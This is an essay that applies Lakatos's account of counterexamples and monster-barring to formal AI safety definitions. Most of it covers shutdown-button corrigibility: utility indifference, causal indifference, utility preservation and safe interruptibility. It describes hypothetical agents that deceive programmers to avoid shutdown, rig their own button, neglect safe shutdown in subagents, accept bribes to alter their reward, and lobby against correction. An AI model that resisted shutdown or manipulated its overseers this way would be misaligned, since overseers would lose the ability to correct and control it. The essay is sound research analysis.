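# Counterexamples and monster-barring in formal definitions of AI safety

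## Lakatos on counterexamples, and what a formal alignment proposal claims

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Some researchers describe an agent and its surroundings in a formal model, define a safety property within that model, and try to prove that a particular design has the property. One such property is corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction, including shutdown, and does not manipulate the people who correct it. Another is low impact, which concerns how little an agent changes the world beyond what its task requires. Critics have offered counterexamples to many of these definitions, typically by describing an agent that satisfies the definition but would still behave dangerously. The researcher who proposed the definition must then decide how to respond to the counterexample.

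Mathematicians have faced that decision for centuries. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, described and named the ways they respond in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and its three later instalments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he was arguing against the picture of mathematics as a series of deductions from concepts carefully fixed in advance. He thought that concepts usually start out vague and become sharp through argument over proofs and counterexamples. The work is a dialogue, nearly all of it about a single formula, between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. Footnotes identify the real mathematicians who held each pupil's position.

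### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. In 1750 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a square-based pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

The teacher in the dialogue presents a three-step version of a proof Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered in 1811. The teacher added the rubber in the first step. Cauchy pictured a rigid surface, and he did not think of its faces or edges as bending when he mapped its network onto a plane.

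1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. All the vertices and edges remain and one face has gone, so the polyhedron obeys Euler's formula exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces of the network until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
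3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Either one edge disappears along with the face, or two edges and a vertex do. In both cases V − E + F stays the same. At the end a single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. The teacher in the dialogue claims less for Cauchy's proof. He treats a proof as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas, which gives critics more places to attack.

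A pupil immediately objects that taking a triangle out of the middle of the cube's flat network removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the lemma in step 3 is false. The cube still obeys Euler's formula. Lakatos called such a case a local counterexample, meaning one that refutes a step of the argument but not its conclusion. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion itself.

The teacher repairs the lemma by specifying that triangles are removed from the boundary of the network. That version also fails, because removing boundary triangles in an unlucky order splits the network into two pieces and changes the total by one. The teacher could now claim that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network connected. He declines, saying that intellectual honesty forbids him to change his position under cover of "I meant", and openly adopts a third version,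 in which some order of removal works. He could also have made the original false lemma a condition of the theorem. That would have been logically sound but nearly useless, since the only polyhedron whose network has no inner triangles is the tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces.

### The monsters and the definitions

Global counterexamples are harder to deal with. The table lists the ones the class discusses and the definition that a pupil called Delta proposes to exclude each one.

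| Counterexample | V | E | F | V − E + F | Definition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cube-shaped hollow inside a cube ("nested cubes") | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | A polyhedron is a connected surface, not a solid |
| Two tetrahedra with an edge in common | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Exactly two polygons meet at every edge |
| Two tetrahedra with only a vertex in common | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 | One can pass from any face to any other without going through a vertex |
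| Kepler's star-polyhedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | The edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices |
| A picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Through every point in space runs a plane that cuts the polyhedron in one single polygon |
| A cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Every edge has two vertices |

Lakatos drew this debate from the history of mathematics. Simon Lhuilier published the nested cubes in 1812–13 after seeing opaque crystals enclosed in transparent ones in a friend's mineral collection. Delta answers that the object is really two polyhedra, one inside the other, and adds that a pregnant woman does not refute the thesis that human beings have one head. Ernest de Jonquières made the same argument, without the pregnancy analogy, when he defended Euler's formula before the French Academy in 1890.

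The star-polyhedron is a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler described in 1619. Its twelve faces are five-pointed stars whose sides cross one another. Delta objects that a star is not a polygon, because its sides meet at points other than the corners. His opponent Gamma replies that the sides cross only because the star is drawn on a flat board. If you build it from wooden rods and lift one slightly, he says, the sides no longer touch. The argument has moved from the meaning of "polyhedron" to the meaning of a more basic term, "polygon", and with the cylinder it moves to a still more basic one, "edge".

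A definition built to exclude one case can easily exclude others. The definition that excludes the picture frame also comes from de Jonquières. Lakatos remarks that it excludes some ordinary dented solids that obey the formula too, and wonders whether de Jonquières noticed.

Long before the cylinder appears, an exasperated pupil proposes to spare Delta further redefinitions by defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The class names this Definition P. It makes Euler's conjecture immune to every possible counterexample by removing its content, since an object must be shown to obey the formula before it counts as a polyhedron. The pupil's proposal is a joke, but some mathematicians seriously suggested something close to it. Ludwig Schläfli, who accepted star-polyhedra in general, refused to count Kepler's as genuine because it did not satisfy the formula. Richard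 Baltzer suggested in the 1860s that solids which break the formula be called "non-genuine" polyhedra.

### Five ways to respond

Gamma first responds to the nested cubes by surrendering. He argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten, so the class should scrap Euler's formula and start afresh. He is logically right about the conjecture, but the class would also throw away the proof, which contains information about why so many solids do obey the formula.

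Delta's method is monster-barring. He rejects a counterexample by redefining a term to exclude it, then presents the claim as the one he held all along. After the counterexample of the nested cubes, he still says "for all polyhedra, V − E + F = 2", but his definition of "polyhedron" has a new clause. The unchanged wording distinguishes monster-barring from an honest restriction and makes the move hard for others to spot.

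Monster-adjustment keeps the object and changes its description. A pupil called Rho denies that the faces of Kepler's star-polyhedron are stars. He points out that each spike has five small triangular sides. If we count these triangles as the faces, the solid has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, so it satisfies Euler's formula: 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are accurate, and the objection to Rho is that he accepts only the one that suits his theorem. Louis Poinsot changed his view in the same way. In 1809 he reported that this solid violates Euler's formula. In 1858, after remarking that one can reduce all polyhedra to ones with triangular faces, he asserted that the formula holds for every polyhedron, including star-polyhedra, without mentioning his earlier finding.

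The pupil Beta prefers exception-barring. He admits that the nested cubes and the picture frame are real exceptions and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When someone reminds him of the twin tetrahedra, he adds "or multiple structure". This is better than monster-barring because it admits the exceptions openly, but Beta has no reason to think his list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor Joseph Gergonne believed that their list was complete, but it lacked the twin tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel found twenty years later. Beta then retreats further, to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This restriction is safer, but it excludes some polyhedra that satisfy the formula. For example, a cube with one corner pushed slightly inwards is no longer convex, though its numbers of vertices, edges and faces are unchanged.

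The teacher recommends lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding that step to the theorem as a condition. The picture frame breaks step 1, because one cannot stretch the rest of it flat after removing a face. So he calls a polyhedron "simple" if it allows this stretching, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This condition also excludes the nested cubes, the twin tetrahedra and the star-polyhedron. A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube on top of it, with 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, for a total of 3. This object is simple but fails at step 2, because the top of the large cube is now a ring around the base of the small one, and a single diagonal across a ring does not divide it into two pieces. Beta suggests restricting the theorem to triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The teacher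 instead takes the condition from the proof, which requires every diagonal to cut its face in two. He calls faces of this kind simply connected, and the theorem becomes "for a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces, V − E + F = 2".

Exception-barring and lemma-incorporation both narrow the claim, but the restriction comes from different places. Beta restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, a condition unconnected with Cauchy's argument, so it doesn't help explain why the exceptions fail. The teacher's conditions come from the steps where the argument can fail. Even with well-chosen conditions, a true theorem can exclude cases where its conclusion holds. Kepler described another star-polyhedron, with 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, which obeys the formula (20 − 30 + 12 = 2) although Cauchy's proof does not cover it.

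### The cylinder and the hidden assumption

The cylinder returns at this stage of the dialogue and causes an instructive quarrel, because it satisfies both conditions of the improved theorem. It meets the first because the rest of the surface can be stretched flat once the bottom is removed. The second requires every diagonal, a line joining two vertices, to cut its face in two. A cylinder has no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so this condition holds vacuously. Yet V − E + F equals 1 instead of 2.

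So the conclusion fails while every stated condition holds. Lakatos calls this a counterexample that is global but not local, and it is the only kind that refutes the improved theorem. The picture frame is both global and local. It contradicts the original conjecture, but it also violates a condition of the improved theorem, so the theorem does not apply to it. The cylinder shows that the proof depended on conditions nobody had written down. Every face that is not a triangle must have at least one diagonal, and the stretched network must stay in one piece whichever face one removes. Lakatos calls such an unstated dependency a hidden lemma, which is the same thing as a hidden assumption in the vocabulary of this subject.

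Alpha, who had mocked Delta's ever-growing definitions, now protests that no serious mathematician would count a cylinder as a polyhedron, and then that everyone had understood the missing clauses anyway. His classmates point out that he has become a monster-barrer. They propose a rule that when a case of this kind turns up, one must state the hidden lemma publicly and add it to the conditions. The new condition has to be one that the proof uses, because many arbitrary conditions would also exclude the cylinder. For example, "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would exclude both the cylinder and the cube.

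### Doubts about the account

In the last instalment of the dialogue, a pupil called Pi defends Delta by arguing that the monster-barrers had not narrowed the concept of polyhedron. When Euler's conjecture appeared, people who spoke of polyhedra had in mind convex solids and a few mildly dented ones, and for those the conjecture was true. The critics then stretched the word, without saying so, to cover hollow cubes and picture frames. They could do this because Adrien-Marie Legendre's definition of 1794, any solid bounded by plane faces, covered far more than Legendre intended. On Pi's account, Delta was trying to state what everyone had originally meant. Pi still sides with the critics, because their stretching led to better mathematics, but his argument is a reason not to presume that anyone who adds a clause to a definition is cheating.

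Some of the added clauses also turned out well. In 1865 August Möbius proposed the definition that excludes the twin tetrahedra. It survived into modern textbooks, including David Hilbert and Stefan Cohn-Vossen's *Geometry and the Imagination*, which gives the definition without mentioning the monsters that prompted it. Delta's first redefinition, of the polyhedron as a surface, also lasted. Cauchy's argument uses only the polyhedron's surface, so later topologists had a reason to adopt the definition that was unrelated to Lhuilier's crystals.

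Scholars have questioned Lakatos's account as a whole, including whether it describes mathematics in general. The logician Solomon Feferman argued in 1978 that the pattern of proofs and refutations fits only part of mathematical practice, and many theorems have indeed lasted centuries without anyone revising their terms. Lakatos had already conceded some of this. The teacher in his dialogue says that proving and improving go together mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the theorem may be identical to the original guess.

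The history is open to question too. Lakatos calls the dialogue a "distilled" history, and he admits in a footnote that Pi's speech is historically false, since Kepler had studied star-polyhedra long before Euler. This did not embarrass him. He wrote that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". His footnotes are therefore better evidence of how mathematicians behave than the plot of the dialogue.

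A third doubt is whether "refutation" is the right word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many of the refutations in the book do not really refute, because something close to the original thesis survives in improved form. Commentators disagree about whether this makes Lakatos a follower of Karl Popper, for whom a refutation should eliminate a conjecture, or of Hegel, for whom a thesis and its opposite resolve into something new. Finally, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited the 1976 book version, disagreed in their notes with the suggestion that no proof is ever secure. They held that modern formal logic lets one make the validity of an inference essentially infallible.

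The names of the five responses are useful for studying safety definitions even if the pattern is far from universal, because using them only requires recognising a response when somebody makes it. The concession about young theories is encouraging, since attempts to define corrigibility or low impact are very recent. Worrall and Zahar's point matters more, because proofs in alignment are often short and use well-established mathematics, while the definitions are new. Most of the problems are therefore likely to be in the definitions.

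### The parts of a formal alignment proposal

Most formal alignment proposals draw on two standard models of choice. In expected utility theory, an agent assigns a utility U(o) to each outcome o and a probability P(o | a) to that outcome given each action a. It takes the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, so the agent ignores any feature of an outcome that does not affect its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if it were maximising such a sum. This is one reason researchers so often use the theory to represent a capable agent.

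A Markov decision process extends this to a series of choices. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the standard version, the agent always knows which state it is in.

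An invented example, simpler than any real proposal, shows the separate parts. Suppose a designer wants a hospital delivery robot that does not endanger people. The *model* is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, each recording where the robot and the people are. Let D be the set of states in which the robot is in contact with a person. The *definition* is that a policy is safe if the probability of ever entering D is zero. To find such policies, let W be the largest set of states outside D such that, from each state in W, some action leads with certainty to a state in W. The *theorem* is that a robot is safe if it starts in W and takes only actions that are certain to keep it there. Every state in W has such an action, so by induction the robot never leaves W, and it therefore never enters D because the two sets share no states.

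The *scope* is the set of agents, environments and attacks to which the guarantee applies. Here, it covers robots that know their state exactly, in buildings where T gives the true probabilities. Finally, the *adequacy claim*, which the proof does not address, is the informal claim that the definition captures the property people care about. In this case, the claim is that a robot that never touches anyone endangers no one.

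Suppose a critic observes that the robot could park across a fire door. It touches nobody, so it is safe by the definition, but it endangers everyone on the ward. Another critic points out that on a wet floor the robot will slide further than T allows and may hit somebody. Neither has refuted the theorem, because a counterexample must satisfy all the assumptions and violate the conclusion, and a correct proof rules out such a case. The wet floor violates an assumption, so it counts against any claim that the guarantee covers real hospitals. The designer can answer by narrowing the scope or improving the model. The fire door case satisfies both the assumptions and the conclusion. It refutes the adequacy claim, so a better proof would not help.

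If a case satisfies every stated assumption but violates the conclusion, the proof contains a mistake or depends on a hidden assumption. Suppose the robot's designer had skipped the construction of W and simply prohibited every action that might lead directly into D, reasoning that a robot whose permitted actions all avoid contact will never make contact. If the robot then enters a narrow corridor with people approaching from both ends, every action, including waiting, risks a collision. "All permitted actions avoid D" is still true, but only because no action is permitted, and the robot has to do something. The statement is vacuously true, just as the claim about diagonals was for the cylinder, which has none. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that a permitted action always exists, which the definition of W makes an explicit requirement. A proof assistant, a program that checks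 each inference of a formal proof, would have caught this gap but not the problem with the fire door.

All five responses are open to the designer whose robot has blocked the fire door. Surrender means giving up the idea that a list of forbidden states can define safety. A monster-barrer would say that "endangering" had always meant endangering by impact, and would keep claiming that the robot endangers no one. A monster-adjuster might redescribe the incident, saying that the fire endangered people and the robot was only present. Exception-barring would restrict the guarantee to buildings without fire doors. In the counterpart of lemma-incorporation, the designer asks what the adequacy claim assumed, finds that every danger was supposed to show up as a state in D, and states that assumption as a condition a buyer can check. A designer who declared that "endangering a person" just means entering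 D would have produced a Definition P for safety.

The analogy with polyhedra is limited because people need the original concept of safety. Pi tells his classmates that after enough proofs and refutations the theorem is no longer about polyhedra, but about whatever objects Cauchy's construction applies to, including a globe with a political map drawn on it. Lakatos regarded that as progress, and for mathematics it probably was, since nobody needed the original concept for anything in particular. A safety researcher who ends up with a true theorem about a neighbouring property may have learned something valuable, but has to argue all over again that the definition is adequate. Whether it was fair to set the awkward case aside depends on what people meant to use the definition for.

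## The shutdown button and utility indifference

Much of the early formal work on corrigibility came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proposed that a corrigible agent should tolerate correction, avoid manipulating its programmers, repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons or at least report that they have broken, and ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do any of this. Whatever its utility function rewards, it can usually get more of it by staying switched on and keeping that function unchanged, so it has an incentive to resist people who want to shut it down or change the function.

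"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) narrows the problem to the crudest form of correction, shutting the agent down. Soares and his coauthors wanted a model small enough to show where the difficulty lies, and did not expect engineers to use the resulting formula in real machines.

### Three steps and five desiderata

In the model, the agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation, and then takes a second action a₂. The observation shows, among other things, whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button. The agent knows the probability of each observation given each first action, and it chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U.

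The programmers start with two utility functions. Call them N, for normal operation, and S, for shutdown. N is a first attempt at describing the task and may contain mistakes. S rewards shutting down safely. The authors simply assume that somebody has supplied S, and they admit that this is unrealistic, since an agent in the middle of constructing a building might endanger people by abruptly letting go of the machinery. The problem is to combine N and S into a single U that meets five desiderata:

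1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

Proposals have failed in two ways: by not meeting the desiderata on this list, and by meeting them all but still falling short of what people mean by corrigibility.

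### The argument against penalties

Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties to N for deception, blocking the button, or building agents without buttons leaves the underlying incentive in place. An agent may have the wrong utility function, which its programmers would change if they noticed the mistake. The agent does better according to that function if they don't notice. A penalty for deception makes some ways of keeping them ignorant less attractive, so the agent benefits from finding a way that the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues object to the search itself, even if it will probably fail, because nobody should run a program that would harm them if it succeeded. They compare adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

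In Lakatos's terms, a list of penalties is exception-barring, and it may be as incomplete as Beta's list of exceptions. The designer's position is worse than Beta's, because a capable optimiser, unlike a polyhedron, searches for gaps in a definition. The argument is weaker for an agent with few options, since its designers may be able to check them all. It also applies to any safeguard that an agent can gain by circumventing, which turned out to include the paper's own proposal.

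### Pricing a shutdown too low or too high

The simplest combination sets U equal to N if there is no press, and pays the agent a fixed amount c for shutting down if there is one. Suppose the agent can carry on with its work in the ordinary way, which is worth 10 by N if no press follows, and that the probability of a press is then 0.5. Or it can spend some effort on deceiving the programmers. That lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

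- ordinary action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- deceptive action: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The agent prefers the deceptive action whenever c is below 7.75. By Theorem 1, the same holds for any action that has a lower value under N but makes a press less likely: the agent prefers it whenever c is below v − pχ/δ. In this formula, v is the value of the deceptive action if no press follows, χ is the value lost through deception, p is the probability of no press after the ordinary action, and δ is how much deception raises that probability. In this example, the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75.

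Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If a different manipulation also lowers the value of the work to 9 but *raises* the probability of a press to 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, and the agent prefers it once c exceeds 10.25. Such an agent might deliberately alarm the programmers so that they switch it off. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives both theorems from the behaviour of a gambler who will accept a smaller prize in exchange for better odds of winning the larger one, and neither theorem relies on anything peculiar to AI.

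In this example any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe, but only because each manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 1. If the penalty were 0.01, the safe range would shrink to between 9.9775 and 10.0025. As the penalty approaches zero, c has to equal the value of normal operation exactly. The programmers cannot calculate that value beforehand, and it changes as the agent's circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than c, and the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a serious setback, normal operation can become worth less than c, which gives the agent a reason to press the button itself.

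### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed letting the agent do the balancing itself, a technique known as utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, U still equals N if there is no press. After a press it equals S plus a compensating term:

f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁]

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected value of U is therefore E[N | no press; a₁] with or without a press. In the example, the ordinary action is now worth 10 and the deceptive one 9 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to deceive, whatever the probabilities are.

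The agent shuts down after a press (Theorem 3), because f does not depend on the second action and so cannot affect that choice. The agent will not sacrifice any amount of N, however small, to change the probability of a press (Theorem 4). Before the observation, it behaves exactly like an N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

This repair resembles lemma-incorporation. Theorems 1 and 2 show that the fixed payoff works only if both branches are worth the same, and the new design takes its condition from that requirement. Unlike a mathematician, who can only add such a condition to the theorem, a designer can also build it into the agent.

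### Two counterexamples from the same authors

Soares and colleagues then gave counterexamples to the proposal. In the first, an agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but this would take a little extra time. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful software is worth 9.99 by N and 0 by S, and careless software is worth 10 by N and −1,000 by S, because the machines would keep running after a press. The compensating term for the careless version is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. If someone presses the button, the agent's total is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10, against 9.99 for the careful version, so it chooses the careless software. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the gain by N and however large the loss by S. The agent has no incentive to preserve its own shutdown mechanism or to build only subagents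 that can be shut down, so the design fails desideratum 4.

The second counterexample, called "managing the news", is subtler. A coin toss will bring the agent 10 units of N on heads and nothing on tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10. The compensating term gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, although the coin is as likely as before to land tails and the agent will now be switched off in half of all cases.

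The arm presses the button when the outcome is bad, and the formula then compensates the agent as if the bad outcome could not have happened. This is harmless when the outcome is a coin flip. But an agent that cannot reach its own button could commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that the programmers press it. If the programmers tend to press the button when things go well according to N, the agent also has an incentive to change the programmers.

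Theorem 4 still holds. It excludes actions that sacrifice N, conditional on no press, in order to change the probability of a press. Building the arm *raises* that conditional value, so the theorem does not apply. The formal description of manipulation was introduced with a warning that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual manipulation. The coin example refutes the adequacy claim, as the fire door example did for the delivery robot. As objections to the claim that utility indifference solves the shutdown problem, both counterexamples are global.

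The researchers surrendered. They wrote that no solution yet existed, and they did not redefine manipulation to exclude the arm. Unlike Gamma, though, they kept the proof and looked for the faulty step. They suspected that managing the news came from conditioning on "no press" and that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They thought the machinery problem was harder, because compensating for whatever goes wrong after a press is central to the technique. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces MIRI's later account of this work, reports that the group took the problem to workshops of mathematicians and that nobody came up with a really good idea.

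### Counterfactual repairs

Changing the weights does not help if the agent still conditions on the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes an agent that gives normal operation a fixed weight of 0.75 and shutdown a fixed weight of 0.25. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The Earth is then safe in every case where the button is not pressed, and the agent gives those cases three-quarters of the weight.

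The alternative is to ask what would happen if something *set* the button to "not pressed" from outside, without changing the causes of the press. Researchers write this as do(no press) in causal notation. In the coin example, do(no press) leaves the coin fair whether or not there is an arm, so the arm is worth nothing.

Readers of the paper reached this repair in the comments on its announcement, *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014; So8res is Nate Soares's username). After two commenters suggested versions, Soares wrote a tidier one. If the button is not pressed, the agent receives N plus the expected value of S under do(press). If it is pressed, the agent receives S plus the expected value of N under do(no press). Soares said this seemed to fulfil all the desiderata but probably had undesirable properties lurking somewhere.

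Armstrong found a counterexample in the same thread. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and someone offers the agent 2 units of N if the button does not count as pressed, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent will never receive the 2 units, but it accepts because it evaluates N in an imaginary world where the button was not pressed, and there the deal gains 2 − 1 = 1 unit. Soares replied that the answer depends on what the intervention changes. If it changes only the signal the agent registers, and the humans still physically press the button, the agent will refuse a deal that refers to the humans but accept one that refers to the signal. He conceded, "Yep, it's blackmailable," which was surrender again. He also mentioned a patch that he called "horribly hacky", in which the agent would act as if nobody could observe the signal or base a decision on it. This would have been exception-barring,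 but he did not adopt it.

Jessica Taylor later worked out a related rule from an idea of Chris Olah's. Her post, *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, considers two copies of the agent's policy. The first determines how probable a press is. The second is then chosen to do as well as possible given that probability, as though it had no influence on it. A policy is optimal if it is the best reply to itself in this sense. The literature calls the approach causal indifference. In a simplified form the agent maximises

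E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)]

This change deals with the machinery as well as the coin. Nothing now compensates the agent for a bad shutdown, so with the figures used earlier, careful software scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and careless software scores 10 − 1,000 = −990.

A commenter replied with another coin example. The agent must make either a paperclip or a staple. Paperclips are valuable if the button is then pressed, and staples are valuable if it is not. The button will be pressed if and only if a coin landed heads, and the agent has already seen the coin. A sensible agent makes paperclips on heads and staples on tails. But if paperclips are worth even slightly more than staples, Taylor's agent always makes paperclips, because the coin and the button are unrelated in its imaginary worlds. Such an agent would not prepare for a press even if it saw its programmers walking towards the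 button.

One reader answered that this "seems to be what we desire", because the coin matters only through the button and the agent was supposed to ignore effects through the button. This answer is monster-adjustment, since it redescribes the awkward behaviour as intended. The critic replied that the agent fails a *further* desideratum, that it should react to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence the shutdown. In the terms of Lakatos's Pi, the critic had stretched the concept, because the original five desiderata include no such requirement, though few people who want a shutdown button would object to adding it. Taylor herself had already found a different fault in her rule. In a ten-step game, some policies that the rule counts as optimal keep making paperclips after the button is pressed, and she could not find a stable rule that prevented this.

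Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, did for both kinds of indifference what Lakatos's teacher did for Cauchy's proof. They asked what would have to be true for each to yield an agent that obeys a well-informed overseer, a property they call shutdown instructability. For utility indifference, they prove a weaker version of the property under four conditions:

- an agent that pursues N as though no press were coming leaves the overseer able to tell when shutdown is needed, and the overseer then asks for it;
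- whatever such an agent did first, it can still obey afterwards;
- every instruction has some chance of being given;
- shutting down does no harm in expectation.

The heavy machinery violates the second condition. Causal indifference avoids the problem because it needs only that *some* obedient policy exists. This is lemma-incorporation, and it shows how much the first condition assumes. Neither method gives the agent any reason to keep the overseer properly informed, so both theorems have to assume that the overseer is informed.

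### Putting the reward function inside the world

All these agents keep their utility function for as long as the model runs. A real agent might edit its own code, which seems to leave the compensating term vulnerable. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study a version of this term for agents that switch from one reward function to another. They acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the term, and suggest making it slightly uneven so that the agent expects more reward if it keeps the term.

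Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, treats this as a fault in the 2015 model. The agent in that model has what he calls a "Platonic" reward function, which sits outside the universe and cannot be altered. The agent does nothing to protect it because it has no need to. Holtman regards this as part of the reason the 2015 design seemed to fail. In Lakatos's terms, he had found a hidden assumption. His own model puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else can change it, and he proves that the corrected agent protects it in a large set of universes.

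Holtman's compensating term also differs, because the agent calculates it from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed. The term equals the value the agent could still have earned by continuing normally minus the value it can earn under the shutdown goal. After the coin has landed tails, the first amount is 0, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm. But on its own the term still cancels whatever the shutdown goal could achieve, so the heavy machinery calculation still applies. Holtman needed further measures as he made his simulations more detailed, including a second correction function. He reports that the full design meets all five desiderata and a sixth of his own.

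In the simulations, an agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. It can divert a tenth of its output into lobbying to have the button pressed earlier or later. The agent lobbies for delay unless the correction is applied. The corrected agent doesn't lobby, however effective lobbying would be, and builds petrol cars until the button is pressed at the end of step 6, then switches to electric cars.

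Holtman supplied his own counterexamples. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, and nothing can prevent it. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensating term. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe it will accept to about 5,000 cars. With a penalty that large, however, the agent may devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites, and anyone who threatens to tamper with its reward function can extort a couple of cars from it.

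He claims corrigibility only for "non-hostile" universes. This is exception-barring, done openly and with some explanation of why the exceptions fail. Another of his restrictions is closer to lemma-incorporation. If pressing or disabling the button happens to increase car production, the compensating term does not remove the agent's incentive to do so. He therefore requires the builders to ensure that tampering with the button leaves the agent worse off, which an engineer can check. In the second version of the paper, he adds that he has since found a counterexample to the list of desiderata itself, an agent that provably satisfies every item and is still less corrigible than one would like.

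### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) extended the problem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot may learn that going out brings little reward and stay indoors. The interruptions were supposed to be external to the task, but they changed what the robot learned about it.

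"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a substitute policy forced on the agent with a probability that rises towards 1 over time. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges on what would be best if no interruption ever happened again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property because it values an action by the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action, even if somebody forces a different one. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimates. In one small example, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with frequent ones, and Sarsa learns a policy worth 1.8 that avoids the place where they happen. The paper repairs Sarsa by having it update on the action it would have chosen itself. Tracing the failure to a single step and changing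 that step is the method of Lakatos's teacher, applied to an algorithm.

The results cover much less than the 2015 problem. Those for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which every state remains reachable from every other, and a robot that could permanently break its off switch would violate that assumption. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, which they present as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Arbital disputes that reading, arguing that these learners tolerate interruption because their design prevents them from representing it, and that a more general intelligence would probably understand that being switched off means achieving less. On this view the theorems are a retreat to a safe domain, like Beta's retreat to convex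 polyhedra. Orseau and Armstrong stated their assumptions, but according to Arbital, press reports presented the work as a general solution to the off-switch problem. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of an agent that knows it will be interrupted at two every morning and ought to prepare for it, which they thought might need a completely different approach.

### A conflict among the desiderata

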